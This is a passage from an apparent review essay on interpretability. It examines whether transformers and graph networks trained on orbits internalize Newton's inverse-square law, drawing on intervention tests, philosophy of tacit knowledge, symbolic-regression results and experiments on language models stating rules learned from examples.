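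The orbits that Liu and colleagues used range from 0.1 to 3.6 units from the sun. Data over that range rule out the straight line and many other curves, but not a rule that matches 1/r² there and departs from it farther out.

### Whether the network computes force from mass

Even if Liu and colleagues had varied the sun's mass, their two-position network couldn't have inferred it. A planet that moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) will next be at about x = 0.98 if GM is 1 and x = 0.94 if GM is 2, so the first two positions don't determine the mass. A third position would, because it gives the planet's acceleration, and acceleration times r² equals GM.

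*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) provides a template for a better test. It studies transformers that receive a parameter of the system along with its past states. The researchers keep the past states fixed, run the network with two values of the parameter, and copy one layer's attention output from the second run (the donor) into the first. They score the result as

R = 1 − (mean squared gap between edited and donor predictions) ÷ (mean squared gap between original and donor predictions)

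For the planet above, an edit that moved the prediction from 0.98 to 0.94 would score 1, and an edit with no effect would score 0. An edit that moved it only halfway would score 0.75 because the gaps are squared, so R can be high even when the prediction falls well short of its target. As controls, the researchers reinsert the network's own activation and try a random change of the same size.

If an orbit transformer received the sun's mass as an input, a high R would show that its prediction depends on mass, but not that the dependence is correct. Doubling GM from 1 to 2 should move the next position 0.04 closer to the sun at a distance of 1, but only 0.01 closer at a distance of 2. Shifts that matched the law over many masses and distances would be good evidence that the network computes force from both.

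An experimenter can also make edits that should not change the output. If one part of an activation encodes only distance, swapping it between two planets at the same distance should leave both predictions unchanged, even if the planets are on different sides of the sun. Researchers call this kind of test causal scrubbing. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) ranks it above showing only that an edit changes the output. Its benchmark for transformers first tests whether a proposed set of internal states predicts which state follows which on held-out data. Testing these transitions matters here because a network can satisfy Li and colleagues' definition of a world model by representing positions and masses, with no rule for force.

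### The same law in different coordinates

Looking for a term like 1/r² inside a network can also be a mistake, because the form of an equation depends on the coordinates. In x and y, a planet's acceleration along x is

−GM x / (x² + y²)^(3/2)

Physicists can describe the same motion using the planet's angle θ around the sun and u = 1/r. Newton's law then becomes

d²u/dθ² + u = GM/L²

where L, the angular momentum per unit of mass, is constant along each orbit. The first term is the rate at which the slope of u changes with angle. On an orbit with a = 1 and e = 0.5, u is 2 at the closest point and 0.667 at the farthest. The first term is −0.667 and 0.667 at those points, so the total is 1.333 both times.

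This equation is linear in u and contains no inverse square. Its solutions are Kepler's ellipses. Because the change of coordinates is reversible, a network that stored u, its slope, the angle and L would have the same information as one that stored position and velocity. It could follow Newton's law exactly without computing 1/r², and a linear probe for force magnitude would score below 1 on it.

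Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it can't show which law the network applies. A network that computed force as 1/r³ would pass because it would treat equal states equally.

### Rules that a system follows but can't state

Philosophers of language met a similar problem with grammar. Fluent speakers follow rules that they can rarely put into words, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that the term "tacit knowledge" distinguishes this from ordinary knowledge. In 1970 W. V. Quine asked what could make one set of rules the speaker's own when several sets fit the same behavior. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view of neural networks, on which a theory of the rules describes an idealized part of what a network does, but the network doesn't embody the theory. Newton's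 law might describe an orbit transformer's accurate predictions in the same way.

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered Quine by appealing to the causes of a speaker's understanding. Evans imagined a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker might learn the 100 meanings separately, while another learns the meanings of the 20 words and a way to combine them. Both understand every sentence. On Evans's account, the second speaker tacitly knows what a name means if a single internal state explains their understanding of all ten sentences containing that name.

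The same contrast applies to gravity. Two programs can each give the force for any combination of ten suns of different masses and ten distances. One looks up each of the 100 forces in a table, and the other stores ten values of GM and ten values of 1/r² and multiplies them. Their outputs are identical, but changing one stored value of GM changes the force at all ten distances, while changing one entry in the table changes only one force. By the Evans–Davies criterion, the multiplying program tacitly knows that force is proportional to mass. It doesn't tacitly know the inverse-square law, because its ten values of 1/r² are separate entries. It would need one step that calculates 1/r² from any r.

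Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the criterion. He required inputs about the same thing to share a feature that sets off the same mechanism, but a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that similar activations are enough, and that transformers give words with related meanings similar embeddings. Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited single facts in the language model GPT-J, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model then usually gave the new answer even when the question was reworded, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

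Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit may therefore miss the mechanism that normally produces the answer. A law is also harder to test than a fact. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to a new city, that city is the right answer however the question is worded, but an edit to the strength of gravity has to change every force in proportion to its old value.

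The criterion also does not guarantee that the rule is correct. A network that used one mechanism to compute 3.03 − 2.02r for every orbit between 0.9 and 1.1 units would meet the criterion for tacit knowledge of a force rule, even though that rule is incorrect.

### A network with a different law for each sample

After fine-tuning, the force predictions of Vafa and colleagues' transformer implied a different formula in each sample of solar systems. If a single state encoding Newton's law explained all those predictions, they should have implied the same law every time. So the fine-tuned network fails the Evans–Davies test for Newton's law.

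Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics. The formulas alone don't establish this. Suppose a network always computed the force as

1/(r² + 0.5)

Near r = 0.5 this falls off roughly as 1/r^0.67, near r = 1 as 1/r^1.33, and near r = 3 as 1/r^1.9. Fitting a power law to each range separately would give three different laws, even though one mechanism produced all the values. This could explain different formulas only if the samples covered different distances or masses, or if the fitting procedure was unstable.

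An intervention could show whether the network uses one wrong rule or many separate heuristics. The experimenter would find an internal state that controls the force in one sample, change it, and check the forces in the other samples. The forces should change in every sample if the network uses a single rule, but mostly in the first if it uses separate heuristics. The result would apply to the fine-tuned network, but not necessarily to the original.

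### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

A network could pass the Evans–Davies test and still be able only to apply its rule, not to use it in any other way. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith made this point in 1993. *Learning and Labeling* (Dennett 1993) quotes their description of such knowledge as "in the system" but not yet knowledge "to the system".

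Dennett compares it to the behavior of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding why this helps it. Symbols are different because people can rearrange and combine them. For example, given an acceleration and a distance, a physicist can rearrange Newton's formula to find the sun's mass. A network trained to predict the next position from past ones has no way to output the mass, even if it uses the mass internally.

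Karmiloff-Smith called the missing step representational redescription. In *Beyond modularity*, she describes it as a process by which information already in a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that mind. She thought that success triggers it, not failure. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Children first use the phrase correctly, then may say "un de mouchoir" for a while when they mean the number, and later return to the correct form. Karmiloff-Smith believed that the early and late speech rested on different representations, although they sounded the same. If she was right, accurate performance can't show whether redescription has happened.

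Karmiloff-Smith applied the idea to an early neural network that had learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children's, its judgments first depended only on the number of weights and later also on their distance from the center. McClelland (2021) recalls in *Representational Redescription* that she told him the network captured the implicit knowledge but left out the redescription.

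McClelland came to agree that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He and Andrew Lampinen later built a system in which a pattern of activation set the connection strengths of a second network, so other networks could operate on that pattern. One of these learned to turn patterns for winning games into patterns for losing them, and could then do this for games it hadn't been trained on. But Lampinen designed and directed the process, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children redescribe their knowledge themselves. Probes for force have the same limitation, because the physicist redescribes what the network encodes.

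### Does it matter whether anyone states the law?

If a network predicts correctly everywhere, a formula adds nothing to its accuracy. Predicting where a planet will be next month requires coordinates, and Newton's formula gives only accelerations, which still have to be turned into a path. Unstated knowledge can also carry over to new tasks. Dennett notes that a trained pianist will probably play an organ's pedals better than an untrained person, even though the pianist has practiced only with the hands.

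Liu and colleagues claim that only a network with the governing mechanism will handle unfamiliar cases. If they are right, that is a reason to want a network to have one correct mechanism, but not to want it to state that mechanism as an equation. In Liao and Cao's comparison, the networks that did well on unfamiliar data did not output an equation.

Browne (1997), in *Putting knowledge to work*, gives more weight to explicit knowledge and argues that it makes flexible thinking possible. Browne thinks this depends on putting the knowledge into an articulate form and connecting it with other knowledge in inference, and sees no clear explanatory role for whether it is available to consciousness. By that standard, a formula that a separate tool extracts from a network could make a physicist's thinking more flexible without changing the network's.

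The strongest argument for a formula is that it gives a prediction at every distance. Nobody can test a network on every orbit, but anyone who reads 3.03 − 2.02r can see that the force reaches zero at r = 1.5 and turns negative beyond it, even without data from that distance. A formula that looks correct is also easier to check. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's law to calculate how fast Mercury's elliptical orbit should turn, and found that it turns about 43 arcseconds per century faster than predicted. General relativity later explained the difference.

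A formula is also easier to share, because people can't easily copy the rule for gravity out of a network without its other 109 million numbers. Dennett gives a different reason, that trained skills don't readily transfer to other individuals, but this doesn't apply to a network, whose weights anyone can copy exactly.

People can use a formula to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Newton's law implies that a body at distance r will escape from the sun if its speed is at least √(2GM/r), which is 1.41 at a distance of 1 in Liu and colleagues' units. All the planets in their training data follow closed ellipses, so only further tests could show whether their networks would predict that a faster planet escapes.

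## Recovering equations from networks by symbolic regression

None of the orbit transformers outputs a formula, so researchers have to fit one, usually by symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits given data. They apply it to a network's predictions or its internal values, and treat the result as a candidate for the rule the network follows. Researchers have recovered Newton's law this way from networks designed around pairs of bodies, but not from general-purpose transformers.

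### How the search works

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed formula, such as a weighted sum, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula's form. The experimenter chooses the variables (say, the distance r) and the operators (addition, multiplication and inverse), and the program combines them into formulas. It stores each formula as a tree in which every variable, constant and operator is a node. The formula 1/r has two nodes, the inverse and r, while 1/(r × r) has four.

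The number of possible formulas grows too fast with length to try them all. With ten symbols, there are 10⁸ strings of length 8 and 10²⁰ of length 20. PySR, the program behind most of the results below, searches by imitating evolution. According to *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), PySR keeps several populations of formulas, repeatedly picks a few at random, compares them for accuracy and brevity, and usually copies the best. It then changes, adds or deletes a node in the copy, or swaps a branch with another formula. Occasionally it simplifies formulas, tunes their constants and moves some between populations.

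Suppose the data are forces of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. The formula 1/r gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25, an average error of 0.15. Mutating it to 1/(r + r) raises the average error to 0.19, so the new formula will probably lose its next comparison. Mutating it to 1/(r × r) instead makes it fit the data exactly.

Real data never fit exactly, and a longer formula can nearly always fit slightly better. PySR therefore keeps the best formula of each length and scores it by its improvement over the next shorter one:

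score = ln(error of the shorter formula ÷ error of this one) ÷ (number of extra nodes)

Tan and colleagues ran such a search on a network trained on particles with inverse-square forces. They looked for a formula for one of the numbers that the network passes between two particles, using variables that included the horizontal and vertical separations Δx and Δy, the distance r, and the masses. The table shows the longest formulas on the final list, with most of their constants omitted. The scores are calculated from the errors.

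| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/(r(r + Δx)) | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The 18-node formula has the best score. Δx/r is the horizontal part of the direction between the particles, so Δx/r³ is the horizontal component of an inverse-square force. The formula mixes this component with the vertical one, and it scores barely better than the 16-node formula. The small margin matters little here because both formulas depend on distance and mass in the right way, but the score is only a rule of thumb for choosing among candidates.

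### Force laws from graph networks

The network in that example is a graph network, which treats bodies as points and their interactions as links. For each pair of bodies, one small network takes their positions, masses and other properties and computes a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages sent to each body, and a second small network computes that body's acceleration from the total. The design follows Newtonian mechanics, with messages in place of forces.

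In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained graph networks to predict accelerations in simulations with known force laws, then fitted formulas to the messages. Fitting formulas separately to the two small networks inside a graph network makes the search feasible. If each requires a search through a billion formulas, two separate searches cover two billion, while a joint search has to cover a billion billion combinations.

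Messages do not automatically resemble forces. Cranmer and colleagues took the most variable numbers in each message, as many as the simulation had dimensions, and tried to predict them from a weighted sum of the true force components. The R² depended on how they had limited the messages during training. These are the results in two dimensions:

| Force law | 100 numbers per message | 2 numbers per message | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size |
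|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spring | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charge | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The short messages work because they add up, as the forces on a body do. If the network is accurate for any number of neighbors, the second small network has to turn a sum of messages into the sum of the matching forces, so each component of the force is a weighted sum of the message's numbers. When the message has as many numbers as the force has components, the relation can be reversed, and each number in the message is a weighted sum of force components.

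By the same argument, the force should also be a weighted sum of the 100 numbers in a long message, so a linear probe that predicts the force from the message might do well on the network in the first column. Cranmer and colleagues instead predicted the message from the force, which fails if the most variable numbers contain anything besides the force. A quantity can therefore be decodable but stored in a form useless for symbolic regression. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment for inverse-square forces, the network with 100 numbers predicted accelerations about as well as the one with two, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the networks.

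One of the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues recovered, for an inverse-square force in three dimensions, was

message ≈ m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³

The recovered equation contains only one of the two masses. Tan and colleagues, who also found one mass missing, explain that the message can be a force, which the second small network divides by the receiving body's mass, or an acceleration, from which that mass has already canceled. Both versions make identical predictions, so the training data provide no basis for choosing the one with both masses.

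Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how dense the surroundings of a clump of dark matter are from the masses and positions of nearby clumps. In a simulation with 215,854 clumps, their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They then repeated the whole procedure without the clumps in the densest surroundings, a fifth of the data:

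| | Error within the training range | Error on the omitted clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less closely than the network did, but was much more accurate beyond that data. This is good evidence that a formula can be useful even when the network predicts better on cases like those in its training data, though the evidence comes from a single dataset and a formula with seven fitted constants.

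### Newton's law from thirty years of planetary positions

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for validation. They gave each body one adjustable number instead of its mass, fixed the Sun's at 1, and tuned the rest along with the network's weights during training.

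PySR then searched more than a hundred million formulas for one that matched the network's force function at 500 points. The best-scoring formula was Newton's law:

force = −G M₁M₂ × (displacement) / r³

The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network, whose forecasts drifted noticeably after several months. The worst mass estimates were for bodies that barely affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. This is expected, because a body's mass cancels from its own acceleration and can be inferred only from its effect on other bodies.

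Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could do this only by building in a lot of physics. They rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special, and gave PySR the distance r as a ready-made variable. They also imposed Newton's second law by dividing each force by the body's adjustable number, and his third law by making the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite.

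The second and third laws together almost guarantee that the masses multiply, as a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows. Call the adjustable numbers v₁ and v₂, and the true masses M₁ and M₂. In the data, body 1 accelerates towards body 2 at GM₂/r², and body 2 towards body 1 at GM₁/r². The network has to produce these accelerations as F/v₁ and F/v₂, with the same F in both. Therefore

F = v₁GM₂/r² = v₂GM₁/r²

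which is possible only if v₁/M₁ = v₂/M₂. A network that gets each pair's accelerations right must learn numbers proportional to the true masses, and a force proportional to their product. Of the two halves of Newton's law, only the dependence on distance was left for the data to determine.

In addition, NASA's HORIZONS service calculated the positions that Lemos and colleagues call observations, using a gravitational model fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The network therefore learned from orbits that had already been calculated using Newton's law, with small relativistic corrections.

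### Five formulas from one transformer

An orbit transformer has no part reserved for the interaction between two bodies, so researchers have to decide which numbers to fit. Vafa and colleagues used the force magnitudes that their transformer predicted after fine-tuning. They gave PySR the true distance r and the true masses m₁ and m₂, and allowed formulas of up to 20 nodes made from addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine and exponentials. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each:

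| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, it is never above 0.001 in these data, so the second formula equals 0.5403 for every planet. In the fourth, 1/m₁ ranges from a thousand to ten million, so the sine varies almost at random from one planet to the next. A search tends to produce formulas like these when no short formula fits, because a rapidly oscillating function can always match a few points by chance. Vafa and colleagues list the formulas without any measure of how well they fit.

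They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but their appendix gives reason to doubt this. It describes the samples as five random draws from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned transformer, so they should cover much the same distances and masses. Getting five unrelated formulas from such similar samples suggests that the search was unstable because the predictions didn't follow any short formula in r, m₁ and m₂. A simple check would be to test each formula on the other four samples.

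The failure came from the transformer, because the same procedure worked on a model that received the true state. This model predicted the force at a new point from the two labeled points with the most similar states, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

But this control also exposes a weakness in the method. A nearest-neighbor model is a lookup table that neither stores nor computes a rule for force, but symbolic regression still recovers the correct law from its outputs because they are accurate. A formula fitted to a model's outputs therefore describes the model's behavior over the tested range, though the model may produce that behavior without containing such a rule.

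In a variant with two bodies of comparable mass, Vafa and colleagues obtained

force ∝ m₁/e^r

They call this equation nonsensical too, but it is much closer to gravity than the other five, since the force is proportional to one of the masses and falls with distance. But the force falls far too steeply at long range. Between 10 and 20 AU, e^−r shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, while 1/r² shrinks by a factor of only 4.

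### Formulas fitted to a probe

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò and colleagues left the networks frozen and fitted formulas to the output of a linear probe. The resulting formula therefore depends on the probe's training labels as well as on the network and the probe.

Their neatest result comes from the simulation of turbulent gas, where the energy per unit of volume is 1.5 times the pressure P. The search returned

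E ≈ 1.48P

which is within 2 per cent of the true constant. However, Internò and colleagues had trained the probe on energies equal to 1.5P. Any probe that reproduces its labels well will output roughly 1.5P, whichever network it reads, and pressure was one of this network's inputs. Similarly, a perfect force probe will always yield the formula that the experimenter used to compute the forces. The formula adds little to the probe's score in such cases. Here it even flatters the probe, whose predictions for unfamiliar cooling rates were off by 37 per cent on average.

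For a simulated red supergiant star, the search returned

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

where ρ is density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's center. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy, and cite as support that it has the same units as pressure. But they had set the search to penalize formulas with inconsistent units so heavily that any surviving term was bound to have the right ones. The target was also internal energy, which by definition leaves out the energy of the gas's overall motion. The extra term may reflect a correlation between speed and internal energy in this star, or it may be an error in the probe.

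Where the networks had failed to learn the dynamics, in the supernova simulations, the search still produced a formula:

E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2)

Internò and colleagues rightly dismiss the equation as spurious, because the probe's output barely correlated with the true energy. But a reader who didn't know the probe's score could take the equation for a real property of the gas, since it has energy rising with pressure, from 0.05 at zero pressure towards a ceiling of 0.35.

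### How much of Newton's law is in the gravity formula

For the orbit transformer, the best formula that Internò and colleagues found was

force ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

They present the first term as the recovered law and the second as residual noise. The first term has the right exponent, which none of Vafa and colleagues' formulas had. But in Newton's law the force is also proportional to the product of the masses, and that product is missing here, although the search had both masses available.

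The planet's own mass is too much to ask for, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path. The star's mass does affect the path, so the fair target is m₂/r². If the star's mass doubles, the force should double at every distance, yet 0.1/r² stays the same. In their main text, Internò and colleagues list m₂ among the variables in the residual, but an added term is a poor substitute for multiplication. It would have to contribute another 0.1 at a distance of 1 and only 0.001 at a distance of 10. (If they scaled each orbit's forces to a maximum of 1, as Vafa and colleagues did for force vectors, the masses would cancel from the labels. The missing masses would then be no fault of the network, but the experiment couldn't test that half of the law.)

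The residual may also be large. A sine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, while 0.1/r² exceeds 1 only at distances below about 0.32. Internò and colleagues print the sine without its contents, so readers can't check their statement that it vanishes. Two simpler formulas on their list give reason for doubt:

force ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16)

force ≈ sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))

Both of the simpler formulas rise from about 0.5 at a distance of 1 to about 0.8 at a distance of 10, whereas gravity should become a hundred times weaker. PySR fitted all three formulas to the same probe's output, so if the simpler two are even roughly right over that range, the sine must account for most of the best formula's value there. The evidence for Newton's law in the best formula is therefore one term with the correct exponent, and that term may matter only close to the star.

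### The variables still come from the experimenter

A linear probe can find only a quantity that someone has thought to test. Symbolic regression can find a formula that nobody has proposed, but someone still has to supply the quantities that appear in it. All five groups that looked for force laws gave the search the distance r ready-made, along with the masses (learned ones, in Lemos and colleagues' case).

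Node counts show how much this helps. With r available, m₁m₂/r² takes eight nodes. If the search had only the x and y coordinates of both bodies, it would have to build r² from them:

r² = (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²

The whole law would then take 20 nodes with subtraction, but Vafa and colleagues' operators don't include subtraction, and without it the law takes 28. Their search was limited to 20 nodes, so it couldn't have found Newton's law in that form even from perfect predictions.

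The choice of operators also affects the result. Vafa and colleagues' search could produce the strange formulas in their table because it included sines and cosines, while Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A physicist who expects a law like Newton's will naturally allow only those four, but an unfamiliar law might need an operator that nobody included.

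### Replacing parts of a network with formulas

SymTorch, software from Tan and colleagues, can test whether a formula describes part of a network. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen component, uses PySR to fit a formula to each output, then replaces the component with the formulas and runs the network. If the network still works, the formulas capture what the rest of the network uses from that component. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on their gravity formulas.

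Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to a network trained on the Lorenz system, three linked equations whose solutions are chaotic. They mixed the three variables into ten observed numbers and trained the network to compress these to three, compute how fast each one changes, and expand the result to ten. The formulas they extracted from the middle step didn't match Lorenz's equations, because the network had learned different coordinates, but their solutions traced the same two-lobed shape. The formulas' squared error was nearly twice the network's on the training trajectory but much lower than the network's over 200 new trajectories, which again favors formulas on unfamiliar data.

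Equations are harder to recover from general-purpose transformers. Tan and colleagues warn that without a suitable structure, a network may spread one function over several components, so that no single component contains a meaningful formula. They replaced feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with formulas, after compressing each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. Replacing four of the 28 blocks made the model 9.8 per cent faster, with a moderate loss of accuracy in predicting text. Most of the loss came from the compression, not the formulas. Each block's eight formulas use 32 unnamed variables, so they don't explain much until someone works out what the variables stand for.

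They also fitted formulas to the answers of another small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on arithmetic problems. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the search chose

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The extra term more likely fits scattered mistakes than a systematic bias in the model, which is how Tan and colleagues interpret it. The sine of a whole number in the hundreds is practically a random number. When x₁ is 300, the formula is too high by 10 for x₀ = 200, too high by 83 for 201, and too low by 13 for 202. The plain product x₀x₁ was also among the candidates, but PySR's scoring rule did not select it.

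### Extracting programs from weights

When ordinary transformers are too tangled for symbolic regression, one option is to train a transformer that is easier to analyze. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer, in which every internal number is a separate variable that later steps can read but not overwrite. Each attention head copies one value from an earlier position, and each small feed-forward unit combines two variables. The choice of which variables to read is spread across variables at first, then gradually narrows during training until each unit has definite inputs.

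PySR then finds a formula for each feed-forward unit. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues test two hypotheses they fixed in advance, that the head copies from a set number of steps back or that it copies the largest or smallest recent value. Software assembles these pieces into a Python program.

One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. The extracted program computed

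V = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56V + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying this out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so the program is an exact solution in an unfamiliar form.

The extracted programs were right every time on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, did so on 21, but it can't handle tasks with continuous values. The new programs could, with small errors. They clearly failed on some tasks, including one about motion in a magnetic field, where the program was right 2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had also left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators can't express, so the success rate applies only to tasks those operators can express.

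A task about a mass on a spring shows that the extracted program needn't be the only one. The transformer normally learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent values of y, it learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both fit the data equally well. Limiting the network's input changed the rule it used, as it did with Liu and colleagues' orbit transformers. The method requires a network built and trained for extraction, so it can't recover a program from an existing orbit transformer.

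### Transformers that write formulas

Some transformers do output equations. NeSymReS, published in 2021, was trained on many pairs of datasets and formulas. Its encoder turns a table of numbers into activations, and its decoder writes a formula one symbol at a time, leaving blanks for constants that a separate program fills in. Van Breda and Acar (2026) found in *Explaining the Explainer* that NeSymReS recovered 61.3 per cent of test formulas without constants and did worse on longer ones.

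They then asked which parts of the encoder are responsible for writing a given symbol, such as "sin". They switched off attention heads and feed-forward blocks by replacing their activations, in one version with averages over 1,000 formulas. They searched for the smallest set of parts that could produce the symbol with the rest switched off, and for "sin" they found a set of 57. The correct symbol was always among the network's top three choices when only these parts were active, and never when only the other parts were.

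Of the 28 sets they found for various symbols, 13 met all three criteria: the set was sufficient, the network failed without it, and it had no superfluous parts. The sets were large, containing 40 to 78 per cent of the encoder's parts.

Van Breda and Acar used these sets to check what probes can reveal. For each set, they trained probes to detect the symbol from ten parts inside the set and ten outside it. Probes on the inside parts were usually somewhat more accurate, but probes on the outside parts also did well, and the difference was statistically significant only for the logarithm. A high probe score on a part therefore didn't show that the network needed that part to write the symbol.

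A transformer like NeSymReS outputs a formula that describes its input data, not its own computation. Given a table of distances and forces decoded from a transformer trained on orbits, it might output 1/r², but a physicist would first have to choose distance and force as the variables.

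## Whether language models can state what they have learned

Unlike an orbit transformer, a language model can write formulas, but it may be repeating them from its training text. Newton's law appears in many textbooks, so writing it doesn't show that a model can infer it from data. A better test is to teach a model a rule through examples alone and then ask it to state the rule.

### Defining a function from its values

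Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*. They picked 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14, and gave each one a random six-letter name. One training example was a few lines of Python that applied a function called "kwoats" to −75, followed by the output, −19, which fits x/4 rounded down. They fine-tuned the model on 96,000 examples, none of which contained a function's definition. About half gave single values like the one above, and the rest combined 8 of the functions by adding them or feeding one into another.

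The researchers then asked the models to define each function in Python, with no examples in the prompt. The models could define most of the simple functions but had trouble with ones that combine multiplication and addition, such as −5x + 3. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, the probability of a correct definition was about 65 per cent for x − 1, but the models showed no sign of success for x + 5. They often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't state which one.

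A model might write x + 14 whatever its training. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues counted how often the model gave each definition when they asked about a different function. A model that gave one of the 19 definitions regardless of the question would score 1/19, or about 5 per cent, on this baseline. When they repeated the experiment with constants of up to about 1,000, the models could still define functions such as x + 883, which are unlikely to appear often in ordinary training text.

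The models may instead have memorised the examples and worked out the rule only when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that hadn't trained on them, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. Overall, this model did worse than the fine-tuned ones, and going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably learned the rules during training, since a model that struggles with examples in its prompt is unlikely to do better with examples it has to recall. The argument is weaker for functions than for some of the other tasks, because the prompted model beat the guessing baseline on functions.

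A model could predict accurately and still describe poorly what it had learned. In one variant, the functions had no names. Each training run used two of five possible functions, and each example showed three input–output pairs from one of them. GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce this mixture almost perfectly, but it did poorly when asked to pick the right functions from a list, although still better than the baseline.

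Models can also get better at answering questions about a rule without getting better at prediction. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four tasks, including this one. GPT-4 answered questions about the hidden facts better on all four, but on three of them it was no better at predicting held-out examples.

A model's answer can be wrong about the world and still accurately report what the model has learned. In a task with biased coins, models trained on a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time gave heads a probability above 90 per cent, so a written estimate of 90 per cent would reflect their predictions despite being wrong about the coin. When Treutlein and colleagues rescored the models' written estimates against the learned probabilities, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell. It therefore remains unclear how far the models' poor answers came from learning the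 wrong bias, and how far from being unable to report the one they had learned.

### Why the model may need to learn very little

GPT-3.5 could presumably compute and write x + 883 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may only have had to connect a made-up name to this ability, and the model could then write the definition as it would for any familiar function. On this account, a model can state a rule it learned from examples only if it already has a way to express that rule.

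Huang, Zhu and Guo (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism explains why language models generalize well from new facts and why they invent false ones. They found that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn to connect facts with their implications if it keeps two of its weight matrices separate instead of merging them. They attribute this to gradient descent, which favors a mathematically simple combination of the two matrices. The network then learns a connection from few examples, whether the connection is causal or coincidental. A fluently stated rule is therefore not evidence that the model has found the right one.

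Combining two newly learned rules is harder. Treutlein and colleagues asked models to apply one function to the result of another, after showing them only individual values of each function. The models beat the baseline by just 6 percentage points. They did better at combining new information with what they already knew. Models trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities named the city 56 per cent of the time, and gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent in a multiple-choice question.

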